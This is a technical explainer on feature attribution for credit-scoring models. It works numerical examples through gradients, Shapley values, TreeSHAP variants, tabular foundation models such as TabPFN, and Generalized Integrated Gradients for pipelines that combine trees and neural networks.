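$$f = 0.4 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{income} > 50] + 0.2 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{income} > 50 \text{ and debt ratio} < 0.3]$$

An applicant with income 60 and debt ratio 0.2 scores 0.6. The baseline, a person with income 40 and debt ratio 0.5, scores 0.

The gradient at the applicant is $(0, 0)$, so plain saliency and gradient times input give both features an attribution of 0. IG does the same, as it does for any function made of steps, even though the model's score rose by 0.6 from the baseline. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, rule out IG for boosted trees for this reason and extend it to functions with jumps.

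Finite differences do give non-zero numbers, but the numbers depend on the step.

| Change to the applicant | Change in score | Change in score divided by step |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by any amount | 0 | 0 |
| Income down by 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Income down by 10 | −0.6 | 0.06 |
| Income down by 20 | −0.6 | 0.03 |
| Debt ratio up by 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt ratio up by 0.1 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Debt ratio up by 0.2 | −0.2 | −1 |

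Shrinking the step, the usual way to improve a finite difference, makes every entry in the last column 0. A large step shows whether there is a threshold within that distance, but dividing by the step gives a slope the model doesn't have.

The Shapley value avoids the problem because it switches each feature all the way from its baseline value to its actual value. If income switches first, the score rises from 0 to 0.4. If income switches after the debt ratio, the score rises from 0 to 0.6. Income's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.5. The debt ratio adds nothing when it switches first and 0.2 when it switches second, so its Shapley value is 0.1. The two values add up to 0.6, as completeness requires. Income gets all of the 0.4 points that depend on it alone and half of the 0.2 points that depend on both features.

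These values measure contribution but not sensitivity, which a gradient is supposed to measure. They would be the same whether the applicant's income was 51 or 500. A loan officer who wants to know how secure this approval is needs to know that a fall in income of 10 would reduce the score to zero.

### How TreeSHAP avoids listing subsets

The number of subsets grows from four with two features to about $10^{30}$ with a hundred. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for trees without enumerating every subset. The version that compares an applicant with a single baseline is the easiest to follow, and Laberge and Pequignot prove that it is correct.

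The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of its terms' Shapley values, so the algorithm can handle each leaf of each tree separately and add up the results. For each leaf, it checks which conditions on the path the applicant meets and which the baseline meets.

| Applicant meets the condition | Baseline meets the condition | What it takes to reach the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either value of the feature will do |
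| Yes | No | The feature must have the applicant's value |
| No | Yes | The feature must have the baseline's value |
| No | No | No mixture of the two people reaches the leaf |

A leaf contributes nothing if no mixture of the applicant's and baseline's values can reach it. This happens, for example, when a feature appears twice on the path and one condition requires the applicant's value while the other requires the baseline's.

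For the remaining leaves, suppose that $a$ features must have the applicant's value and $b$ features must have the baseline's value. Only one of the $2^{a+b}$ ways to mix these features reaches the leaf. Almost every term in the Shapley formula is then zero, and one term per feature is left. Each of the $a$ features receives

$$v_l \, \frac{(a-1)! \, b!}{(a+b)!}$$

and each of the $b$ features receives

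$$-\, v_l \, \frac{a! \, (b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

The lending model can be drawn as one tree that tests income first and then, for incomes above 50, the debt ratio. Its leaves hold 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The 0 leaf contributes nothing. A mixture reaches the 0.4 leaf only if it has the applicant's income and the baseline's debt ratio, so $a = b = 1$, and the leaf adds 0.2 to income and subtracts 0.2 from the debt ratio. A mixture reaches the 0.6 leaf only if it has both of the applicant's values, so that leaf adds 0.3 to each feature. The totals are 0.5 for income and 0.1 for the debt ratio, as before.

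This takes one pass through each tree, in time proportional to the number of nodes. For $T$ trees with $L$ leaves each and $R$ baselines, the running time is $O(TRL)$. *Explainable AI for Trees* averaged over 200 baseline rows. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes a later algorithm, PLTreeShap, which processes the trees and baseline rows in advance. Its running time grows with the number of applicants plus the number of baselines, instead of their product.

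Lundberg and colleagues' original version needs no baseline rows because it uses the number of training examples that reached each node, which tree libraries store with the model. When a node tests an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by these counts. On the way down, it tracks the proportion of feature subsets of each size that would reach each leaf, because the Shapley weights depend on subset size. For $M$ features and $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, this takes $O(TLD^2)$ time, compared with $O(TL2^M)$ for brute force. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

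Methods that only query the model are much slower. *Explainable AI for Trees* estimates that these methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to get precise values for its experiments on a kidney disease model with 333 features.

The original version, now called path-dependent TreeSHAP, replaced a simpler method by Saabas. That method follows the applicant's path through the tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature tested at that point. The credit depends on the order of the tests, as Lundberg and colleagues show with two trees that score disease risk for a patient with a fever and a cough. The first tree gives 80 points if both symptoms are present. The second does the same and adds 10 points for a cough. Since a cough matters more in the second tree, training puts it at the root. The Saabas score for the cough then falls from 40 to 25, while its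 Shapley value rises.

The latest version of TreeSHAP brings a derivative back. Suppose that income takes the applicant's value with probability $p_1$ and the baseline's value otherwise, and that the debt ratio does the same with probability $p_2$. The expected score of the lending model is

$$F(p_1, p_2) = 0.4\, p_1 + 0.2\, p_1 p_2$$

This function is smooth, with derivatives $0.4 + 0.2\,p_2$ for income and $0.2\,p_1$ for the debt ratio. If both probabilities rise together from 0 to 1, the derivatives average 0.5 and 0.1, which are the Shapley values. This calculation applies IG to a relaxation in which the presence of a feature varies continuously while its value still jumps.

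In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) apply the same idea to the path-dependent version and find that eight points are enough to compute the average to machine precision. On 12 benchmark models, their code ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, has merged the code.

These algorithms work without the gradient of the score but require access to the model's internals. They use the feature and threshold of every test, the value of every leaf, and either the node counts or a set of baseline rows. Someone who can only submit applications and read scores has to estimate Shapley values with KernelSHAP or a similar method.

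### What the score is when a feature is absent

A lender usually wants to compare an applicant with past applicants in general, and the baseline is then a distribution of people. The Shapley formula needs the score $v(S)$ when only the features in $S$ are known. There are two common definitions:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

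The interventional definition fixes the known features and draws the others, $X_{\bar S}$, from the whole population. The conditional definition draws them only from people who share the known values. Some papers call them marginal and observational, respectively. If the features are independent, the two definitions give the same result.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a two-feature example to show how much they can differ. In lending terms, suppose a model outputs 1 for high incomes and 0 for low ones, and ignores the debt ratio. Half of all applicants have high incomes, and in the data exactly those applicants have low debt ratios. The model outputs 1 for an applicant with a high income and a low debt ratio, and its average output over the population is ½.

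Under the interventional definition, knowing the debt ratio leaves the expected output at ½, because income values are still drawn from the whole population. Income gets all the credit, ½, and the debt ratio gets 0. Under the conditional definition, a low debt ratio implies a high income, so the expected output rises to 1. Each feature then gets ¼, although the model never uses the debt ratio.

Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional result a mistake. They distinguish an applicant's real debt ratio from the number someone types into the lender's software. Real income and debt may influence each other or share a cause, but the typed numbers are the only causes of the software's score, and a person can change one without changing the rest. The interventional average measures the effect of such a change, and computing it requires no knowledge of what causes what among real borrowers.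 Lundberg and Lee had defined their method, SHAP, with conditional averages and used interventional ones as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional averages are the correct ones and that better estimates of the conditional averages would make the explanations worse.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on the purpose. They recommend interventional values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about the data behind it. To test the first recommendation, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced the values of as many as ten of them, in rank order, with the population average. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the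 interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

That result was almost guaranteed. In a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score changes when the feature is set to the average. The experiment confirms that interventional values describe how the model calculates its score, but it cannot show whether an applicant who followed the advice would be more likely to repay.

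For the second recommendation, Chen and colleagues took measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because the dropped genes also received credit. Interventional values improved when they switched to an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. A researcher who wants to learn about the data can therefore get some of the benefit of conditional values by changing the model instead.

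Conditional values can also help a lender look for proxies. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, a mortality model did not include body mass index, yet conditional values gave the feature credit because it is correlated with waist circumference and other features in the model. If a lender removes a protected characteristic and it still receives credit, other columns may be acting as proxies for it. Chen and colleagues point out that simpler correlation checks can find proxies too.

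*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a practical drawback of each definition. Interventional values, like perturbation methods, depend on the model's output for unrealistic combinations of features. Conditional values require a second model of how the features are related, and errors in that model end up in the explanation. They may also require estimating $2^M$ conditional averages. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) estimate these with TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tables, which avoids training a new model for each one.

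Interventional values are the better choice for a rejected applicant who wants to know what the lender's model did, because they assign zero to any column the model ignores. Even with these values, retraining on the same data can change which of several correlated features ranks first, as Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show in *The Attribution Impossibility*.

### Which definition the software uses

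According to Laberge and Pequignot, the SHAP library computes interventional values for trees whenever the user supplies a reference dataset. Path-dependent TreeSHAP, which Wettenstein and colleagues call the most widely used variant, gives only a rough estimate of the conditional average. Its estimate can depend on the order of the tests in the tree, even when that order doesn't affect any score.

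The earlier lending model illustrates this. Suppose its training data contain 100 applicants. Forty have both an income above 50 and a debt ratio below 0.3, forty have neither, ten have only the high income, and ten have only the low debt ratio. The average score is 0.28, so there are 0.32 points to divide for the applicant who scores 0.6. The table treats applicants on the same side of a threshold as alike.

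| Method | Score if only income is known | Score if only debt ratio is known | Value for income | Value for debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Conditional | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests income first | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests debt ratio first | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The last two rows describe two trees that compute the same function on the same data. Path-dependent TreeSHAP returns the correct conditional average for the feature at the root, because the node counts below the root reflect the correlation. For the other feature, it returns the interventional average, because the counts at the root come from the whole population. As a result, the debt ratio's value is five times as large in one tree as in the other.

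*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that path-dependent values can depend on how a tree is built, whereas true interventional and conditional values cannot. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example of two trees with identical predictions in which the path-dependent values for the same feature have opposite signs. A lender that uses these values to explain a rejection could therefore give an applicant a reason that reflects the layout of the trees. Supplying a set of baseline rows avoids this but takes more computation.

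### Units, categories and missing values

Even if a lender replaced its trees with a smooth model, the gradient would be hard to interpret, because the columns of a table have no common scale. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars makes the derivative with respect to income 1,000 times as large, so plain saliency could rank income above or below the debt ratio depending on the unit.

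Gradient times input cancels the unit but depends on where the scale starts, so age and year of birth get different scores despite carrying the same information. IG and Shapley values avoid both problems because they use the difference between the input and a baseline. Lenders can also standardise each column by dividing it by its standard deviation. A small change then means a small fraction of the typical spread, which is a convention and may not correspond to any change a borrower could experience.

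Trees do not need standardised columns, because a threshold split depends only on the order of the values. In the experiments in *Explainable AI for Trees*, the boosted trees used the medical data in its original units, while the linear models and neural networks needed it standardised.

Categories have no order. If a table codes salaried as 1, self-employed as 2 and retired as 3, a derivative with respect to the code describes a move from salaried towards self-employed that no applicant can make. The usual alternative is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column containing 0 or 1. This removes the false order but splits one fact about the applicant into several features.

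Splitting a category into separate columns affects Shapley values too. Suppose a leaf worth 1 point requires "salaried" to be 1, "self-employed" to be 0 and income to exceed 50. The applicant meets all three conditions and the baseline meets none. With three separate features, each gets ⅓, so employment gets ⅔ in total. If employment counts as one feature, it and income each get ½. The separate calculation also requires scoring impossible applicants who are both salaried and self-employed, or neither. Laberge and Pequignot adapted TreeSHAP to switch all the columns of a category together, which the SHAP library did not support when they published in 2022.

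Missing values create another kind of jump, because no small change turns a blank field into an income of 60. Linear models and neural networks usually need the blank filled in first, often with the column's average. XGBoost instead learns during training which branch a blank should take. Merrill and colleagues observe that a model that handles blanks itself provides a natural definition of an absent feature, because one can delete the value and read the score. In lending, though, a blank may be informative. If applicants who leave the income field empty default more often, the model may penalise the blank, and the attribution for income then includes that penalty.

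### How trees compare with newer models

Boosted trees were the usual first choice for tabular data for many years, but they no longer have a clear lead in accuracy. *TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated benchmark, compared 16 models on 51 datasets in about 25 million runs. Recent neural networks matched or beat boosted trees, as did foundation models pretrained for small tables. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) names the foundation models TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2 as the state of the art on that benchmark. It still includes CatBoost, a boosted-tree library, as a baseline that performs very well without tuning.

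TabArena covers small and medium-sized tables whose rows all come from the same distribution. As of 2025, coverage of large tables and data that change over time was still only planned. A big lender has millions of past loans and applicants whose circumstances shift with the economy, so the benchmark is weak evidence about which model would work best for that lender.

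## A tabular foundation model

A lender who replaces boosted trees with a neural network can compute a usable gradient on the same table of applicants. TabPFN is a good example because it is differentiable and among the most accurate models for tables. It is a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables so it can make predictions on a new table without further training.

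Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) presents the latest version, released in September 2026, which ranks first on TabArena. It also ranks first overall on BeyondArena, a benchmark that adds large tables and data that change over time. Tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks do better on those two kinds of data, but those networks also have gradients.

### A whole table as input

TabPFN's weights contain nothing about any particular lender, whereas most models store what they learned about past borrowers in their weights. The user gives the network a table of past applicants with known outcomes, called the context, and the row of a new applicant. A single forward pass then returns the probability of default. This is called in-context learning, and TabICL, another tabular foundation model, also uses it. The prediction is a function $f_\theta(x, D)$ of the new row $x$ and the context $D$, with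 fixed weights $\theta$.

The network turns each cell of the table into a vector and uses attention to pass information from the context rows to the new row. Apart from some preprocessing, these are the usual steps of a transformer, so the backward pass can compute gradients for the new row and the numbers in the context.

A toy model with one attention step shows what the two gradients mean. Suppose the context holds two past applicants, one with an income of $x_1 = 40$ who defaulted and one with an income of $x_2 = 60$ who repaid. The model averages their outcomes, 0 and 1, with weights proportional to $e^{-(x - x_i)^2/200}$, so that similar incomes count more. The predicted probability of repayment is then

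$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\big[(x - x_1)^2 - (x - x_2)^2\big]/200\big)}$$

For a new applicant with income 55, $p$ is 0.73. The derivative of $p$ with respect to that income is 0.039. With respect to the defaulter's income, it is −0.029, because raising that income makes the defaulter more similar to the new applicant. With respect to the income of the person who repaid, it is −0.010, because raising that income makes that person less similar to the new applicant. The three derivatives add up to zero because raising all the incomes equally does not change $p$.

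The gradient with respect to the new row is ordinary saliency, which describes how the prediction would respond to a slightly different applicant if the context stayed the same. The gradient with respect to the context describes how the prediction would respond if an old record had been slightly different. With boosted trees, a lender would have to retrain the model to find that out. A lender could use a large gradient to spot a prediction that depends heavily on one possibly mistyped record. The gradient may be a poor estimate of the effect of deleting the record, which is a bigger change.

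Taking derivatives with respect to the outcomes in the context is harder. In a regression task, such as predicting the amount lost on a loan, the outcome enters the network through a linear map and can change by small amounts. A class such as "default" enters as a learned vector, so the derivative is taken with respect to that continuous vector rather than the class itself.

### Where the gradient breaks or blurs

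TabPFN-3.5 encodes each number as its standardised value, the sines and cosines of that value at several learned frequencies, and its rank among the context rows, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Prior Labs added the ranks in this version because they spread out extreme values and do not depend on the column's scale.

A rank is a step function, which jumps whenever the applicant's income passes that of someone in the context. Suppose the context incomes are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a simple model computes

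$$\text{score} = 0.005 \times \text{income} + 0.4 \times \text{rank}$$

where the rank is the share of context incomes below the applicant's. Between a baseline income of 30 and an applicant's income of 70, the score rises by 0.4, half of it through the income and half through the rank. The derivative is 0.005 almost everywhere, so IG gives income a score of 0.2 and misses the other half.

Real TabPFN predictions probably depend on the ranks more for some tables than for others. The completeness check would reveal a large loss, and a user could reduce it with a relaxation that interpolates the rank between neighbouring context values. Other steps affect the derivative with respect to the new row in different ways.

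| Step | Effect on the derivative |
|---|---|
| Clipping standardised values at ±100 | Zero beyond the clip |
| Sines and cosines | High frequencies can make it fluctuate quickly |
| Number codes for categories | It describes codes between real categories |
| Flag for a missing value | No useful derivative, because a field is either blank or filled |
| Averaging eight passes with slightly altered inputs | The result is the average of eight gradients, which can hide disagreement between them |

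To answer quickly, these models can process the context once and store the results. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3, the previous version, rounds the stored numbers to eight bits by default, which changed predicted probabilities by up to 0.14. For TabICLv2, the largest change was 0.015. The new row still has a gradient, but the context no longer does. An explanation computed without the rounding may describe a different prediction from the one the applicant received.

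Prior Labs' official software package, *TabPFN*, lets users download the weights for non-commercial use and run them in PyTorch, a library that computes gradients. Its standard interface takes ordinary data tables, which don't track gradients, so a user who wants them has to work directly with the underlying network. For commercial users who need speed, the company converts TabPFN into a small neural network or a tree ensemble. A lender who chooses the tree ensemble can't compute gradients but can use TreeSHAP.

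### Shapley values in practice

The official tools for explaining TabPFN mostly use Shapley values. Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN-3*, report that this version computes them up to 120 times faster, and Prior Labs' *Changelog* (2026) lists SHAP explanations that need less computation among its November changes. Speed matters because, by default, the model reprocesses the whole context at every call. Scoring 100 altered applicants one at a time therefore takes almost 100 times as long as scoring them together. Scoring them together does not change the results, because the new rows do not influence one another.

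Since August 2026, the software has also been able to output the decoder's attention weights. These show which context rows the model uses, but they don't measure how much the prediction would change if a row were removed.

### TabPFN as a tool for explaining other models

TabPFN can also help explain a different model. Conditional Shapley values need the conditional average of the prediction for every subset $S$ of the features. That average is also the best guess of $f(x)$ from the features in $S$, if squared error measures the quality of a guess. A regression of the model's predictions on those features therefore estimates it. Olsen and Christensen compared several ways of doing this with TabPFN versions 2 and 2.5:

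- Separate regression runs TabPFN once for each subset, with a context that contains only the columns in $S$.
- The direct surrogate uses one complete context for all subsets and marks the other columns as missing in the new row.
- The augmented surrogate also blanks out columns in the context, so that TabPFN sees examples of each pattern of missing values. A variant uses a different context for each subset size.

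Olsen and Christensen first tested the methods on simulated data with eight features, for which they could calculate the true Shapley values. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. Methods that assumed a normal distribution were even more accurate on these data, which were normally distributed, but they got notably worse on data with a different distribution. Using one pass instead of the usual eight reduced the prediction time from 134 to 18 seconds with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

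The true values are unknown for five real datasets, so Olsen and Christensen measured the average squared difference between each subset's estimate and the full prediction. A smaller difference is better. The table gives the best result for TabPFN with separate regression.

| Dataset | Features | Model explained | TabPFN | Leading rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numbers only | 7 | Projection pursuit regression | 1.135 | 1.169 (projection pursuit) |
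| Abalone, all columns | 8 | Projection pursuit regression | 1.142 | 1.180 (variational autoencoder) |
| Diabetes | 10 | Partial least squares | 0.125 | 0.126 (linear regression) |
| Wine | 11 | Random forest | 0.129 | 0.071 (random forest) |
| Adult | 14 | CatBoost | 0.029 | 0.026 (CatBoost) |

Even a perfect estimate would have some error on this measure, because a few features cannot fully determine the prediction. This unavoidable error is the same for every method, so a small difference in the table can be a larger share of the avoidable error than of the total error.

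On the Wine dataset, TabPFN's error was 80 per cent higher than the random forest's, and some versions scored 0.145, the same as a method that assumes the features are independent. Olsen and Christensen attribute this weakness to the steps in the random forest's predictions, which a smooth model imitates poorly. The result contradicts their conclusion that TabPFN is only marginally worse where it does not win.

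The time savings also depend on the comparison. On the full Abalone data, TabPFN took four minutes and the autoencoder almost 12 hours, but projection pursuit regression scored 1.185 in under four minutes. On Diabetes, linear regression took two seconds and TabPFN over 12 minutes. TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods on ordinary processors, so these times are not strictly comparable. The clearest saving was on Adult, where TabPFN took three days instead of 35.

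The direct surrogate did badly. On Diabetes, version 2.5 scored 0.449, more than twice the 0.196 of the method that assumes independence. Merrill and colleagues had suggested that a model with built-in handling of blanks provides a natural definition of an absent feature. TabPFN accepts blanks, but this result shows that its prediction for a row with blanks can be far from the conditional average. Olsen and Christensen suspect that the artificial tables used for pretraining contained too few entirely blank columns.

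### Shapley values as part of the model

Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid a separate explanation step. Their model, ShapPFN, outputs a base value and one number $\phi_j$ per feature, and its prediction is their sum:

$$f(x) = \text{base} + \sum_{j} \phi_j(x)$$

Completeness is therefore automatic, but it does not guarantee that the $\phi_j$ are Shapley values. During training, the procedure also picks random subsets of features and replaces the other features with values from random rows. It penalises the network when its average output on these altered rows differs from the base value plus the $\phi_j$ of the kept features. The penalty uses the KernelSHAP weights, so the targets are interventional Shapley values.

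On 14 datasets with few features, the attributions agreed closely with KernelSHAP's explanations of the same model ($R^2$ = 0.963). Explaining 50 rows took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. A few slow datasets raised KernelSHAP's average, and the typical speed-up was about 1,400-fold. Without the penalty, $R^2$ fell to 0.179 even though the attributions still added up to the prediction, so completeness alone is weak evidence that an attribution is right.

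The penalty did not reduce accuracy. ShapPFN's average area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, was 0.848, the same as for a similar network without Shapley outputs. TabPFN version 2 reached 0.872. ShapPFN explains only its own predictions, so a lender would have to give up some accuracy to use it instead of TabPFN version 2. Sena and Azevedo trained ShapPFN only on tables with two to five features and did not check its explanations on wide tables, where KernelSHAP is too slow to provide a reference.

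### Importance scores without queries

Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, go further and estimate Shapley values without querying the model, using only a table of inputs and the model's predictions for them. To train ExplainerPFN, they generated artificial tables, fitted a small neural network to each one, and computed that network's Shapley values as the targets for ExplainerPFN to predict. A final step adjusts its output to satisfy completeness.

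The recorded predictions do not always determine the correct explanation. In the earlier example, half of the applicants have high incomes, and exactly those applicants have low debt ratios. Suppose one model approves people with high incomes and another approves people with low debt ratios. Both make the same predictions for everyone in the table, so ExplainerPFN must give the same explanation for both. For an approved applicant, the interventional values are ½ for income and 0 for the debt ratio in the first model, and the reverse in the second. If both models are equally likely, the best guess is ¼ for each feature. This is the conditional Shapley value, which describes the data correctly but is wrong for both models. A single query about someone with a high income and a high debt ratio would tell the models apart.

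Fonseca and Stoyanovich accept this and say that their method aims to be true to the data. But they evaluate it against the SHAP values of particular models, so a low score may reflect estimation error or a real difference between the model and the data. Across 11 datasets with four to ten features, the correlation with SHAP ranged from 0.098 to 0.897 for random forests (median 0.443) and from 0.058 to 0.880 for neural networks (median 0.463). On German Credit, the lending dataset in the group, the correlations were 0.160 for random forests and 0.213 for neural networks.

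Accuracy fell as the number of features grew, and on artificial tables with 50 features the average correlation was 0.13. For random forests, an ordinary TabPFN given ten real SHAP explanations beat ExplainerPFN on seven of the 11 datasets. The experiments did not include another obvious baseline, a surrogate fitted to the recorded predictions and explained with TreeSHAP.

ExplainerPFN's explanations for individuals can be badly wrong. In a test on health insurance coverage, its scores for one person had a correlation of −0.999 with SHAP's. SHAP gave sex a strongly positive score, and ExplainerPFN gave it a strongly negative one. Fonseca and Stoyanovich offer ExplainerPFN partly for detecting discrimination, though they recommend it only for preliminary screening. Given this result, even preliminary screening should not rely on one person's scores.

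### A gradient method for tabular networks

Gradient methods for neural networks on tables have had less testing than those for images. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, built three artificial tasks with 20 features, most of them pure noise, and trained an ordinary neural network on each. The paper also proposes a new method. It averages the products of gradients over the training data to get a matrix $M$, and uses $M$ to filter the gradient $g$ for the row being explained:

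$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\mathsf T}, \qquad a_j = (x_j - x_j')\,(gM)_j$$

The method also drops the weakest directions in $M$, which are supposed to be noise. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the scores that Katakam treats as correct.

| Task | AGOP-IxG | SHAP | IG | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.707 | 0.642 | 0.559 | 0.521 |
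| Sparse, non-linear | 0.516 | 0.511 | 0.403 | 0.400 |
| Interactions | 0.534 | 0.466 | 0.432 | 0.431 |

AGOP-IxG also gave the noise features the least credit and took at most a tenth of a second per dataset, compared with 33 seconds for SHAP. The correct scores come from the formula that generated the data, but the network may have learned something else. It reached 100 per cent accuracy on training labels that contained random errors, so it had probably learned to use some of the noise. A faithful attribution should then give the noise features some credit, which counts as a mistake on this benchmark. With ROAR on two real datasets, including one of credit card defaults, five methods scored within 0.01 of each other, and AGOP-IxG ranked last on one and third on the other.

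The filter can also give credit to a feature that does not affect the score being explained. Suppose the score for class A is $x_1$, the score for class B is $x_1 + x_2$, and the classifier assigns half the training rows to each class. The gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and for a row in class A the filter turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 0.5)$. The second feature helps decide between the classes but does not affect the score for A, so plain gradient times input would correctly give it 0.

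## A lending score that combines trees and a neural network

Some lenders combine boosted trees with a neural network. Merrill and colleagues designed Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG) for such systems while working at ZestFinance, a lending-software company. In a typical pipeline, a tree model and a network each score the applicant, and a weighted sum or another network combines the two scores. The last step converts the combined score to a rank, the share of past applicants who scored lower. A lender that wants to approve the top 30 per cent of applications can then approve everyone with a rank above 0.7.

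### Where the derivative stops

Let $t$ be the output of the trees, $n$ the output of the network, $c$ the combining model and $R$ the conversion to a rank. The final output is $y = R(c(t(x), n(x)))$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = R'(c)\left[\frac{\partial c}{\partial t}\frac{\partial t}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial c}{\partial n}\frac{\partial n}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

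The derivative of the trees is zero almost everywhere, so the first term in the bracket disappears and the gradient describes only the network's branch. The whole bracket is then multiplied by the derivative of the rank step. A rank counted from a list of past applicants is a step function, like the ranks inside TabPFN-3.5, so its derivative is also zero almost everywhere and the network's term disappears too. Merrill and colleagues avoid this by joining points on the steps with straight lines, which gives the rank a usable slope.

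To see how much the gradient can miss, we can add a smooth term to the two-threshold loan score, as a stand-in for the network:

$$s = 0.4 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{income} > 50] + 0.2 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{income} > 50 \text{ and debt ratio} < 0.3] + 0.01 \cdot \text{income}$$

The applicant, with income 60 and debt ratio 0.2, now scores 1.2. The baseline, with income 40 and debt ratio 0.5, scores 0.4. The derivative with respect to income is 0.01 along the path, and IG multiplies it by the difference of 20, so income gets 0.2 and the debt ratio gets 0. The score rose by 0.8, so IG misses three quarters of the change. IG returns only zeros for a pure tree model, which is an obvious warning, but here it returns a plausible number.

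### Crediting each jump to the feature that caused it

GIG follows the same straight line from the baseline to the applicant. It first lists every threshold in the trees and finds the points where the line crosses one. At each crossing, it measures the jump in the output and credits it to the feature that crossed. Between crossings the trees' outputs are constant, so GIG holds them fixed and integrates the gradient as IG does.

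| Part of the path | What happens | Change in score | Feature credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to halfway | Income rises from 40 to 50 | 0.100 | Income |
| Halfway | Income crosses 50 | 0.400 | Income |
| Halfway to two thirds | Income rises to 53.3 | 0.033 | Income |
| Two thirds | Debt ratio crosses 0.3 | 0.200 | Debt ratio |
| Two thirds to end | Income rises to 60 | 0.067 | Income |

Income gets 0.6 in total, 0.4 from its jump and 0.2 from the smooth term. The debt ratio gets 0.2, and completeness holds.

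The method works the same way after the conversion to a rank. Suppose that a score of 0.4 has rank 0.2, a score of 0.9 has rank 0.7 and a score of 1.2 has rank 0.85, with straight lines in between. Income's jump takes the score from 0.5 to 0.9 and raises the rank by 0.4. The debt ratio's jump takes the score from 0.933 to 1.133 but raises the rank by only 0.1, because fewer past applicants have scores in that range. The smooth parts add 0.15 to income's attribution, so income gets 0.55 and the debt ratio 0.10. The debt ratio's share of the total falls from 25 to 15 per cent. A lender therefore can't get the attributions for the rank by multiplying those for the raw score by a single factor.

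### How the split differs from the Shapley value

For the raw score, the Shapley values are 0.7 for income and 0.1 for the debt ratio. They differ from GIG's attributions because 0.2 points require both a high income and a low debt ratio. The Shapley value divides these points equally, while GIG gives them all to the feature that crosses its threshold last. Which feature crosses last depends on how far the baseline is from each threshold.

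| Baseline debt ratio | Order of crossing | GIG: income | GIG: debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Income first | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.40 | Both together | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.35 | Debt ratio first | 0.8 | 0 |

All three baselines have the same model score and the same Shapley values. With GIG, moving the baseline's debt ratio from 0.41 to 0.39 reduces the attribution to debt ratio by 0.2 points. Averaging over many baselines would soften this effect. The order in which features cross their thresholds can also depend on how the lender records them. With a baseline debt ratio of 0.41, income crosses first. If the lender recorded income as a logarithm, the debt ratio would cross first, although trees with the matching threshold would make the same predictions.

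When $k$ features cross together, GIG applies the Shapley formula to the model's values in the $2^k$ corners around the crossing point. Merrill and colleagues report that at most a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one feature. Such crossings could be more common in a table with many yes-or-no columns. If the trees split these columns at 0.5, all the columns that differ between applicant and baseline cross together, exactly halfway along the path.

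### What the uniqueness proof establishes

Merrill and colleagues prove that GIG is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms, for any function whose jumps all occur at thresholds on single features. Four of the axioms are familiar from IG and the Shapley value: completeness, linearity (the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of their attributions), no credit for features the model ignores, and equal credit for features the model treats identically. The others are more specific:

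- Strong symmetry extends equal treatment to pairs of models. If two models differ only in that two features have swapped roles, the credits swap too. This applies where the function is continuous.
- A feature with the same value in both inputs gets no credit.
- Exchanging the applicant and the baseline reverses the sign of every attribution.
- Changes to the model away from the path do not affect the attributions.

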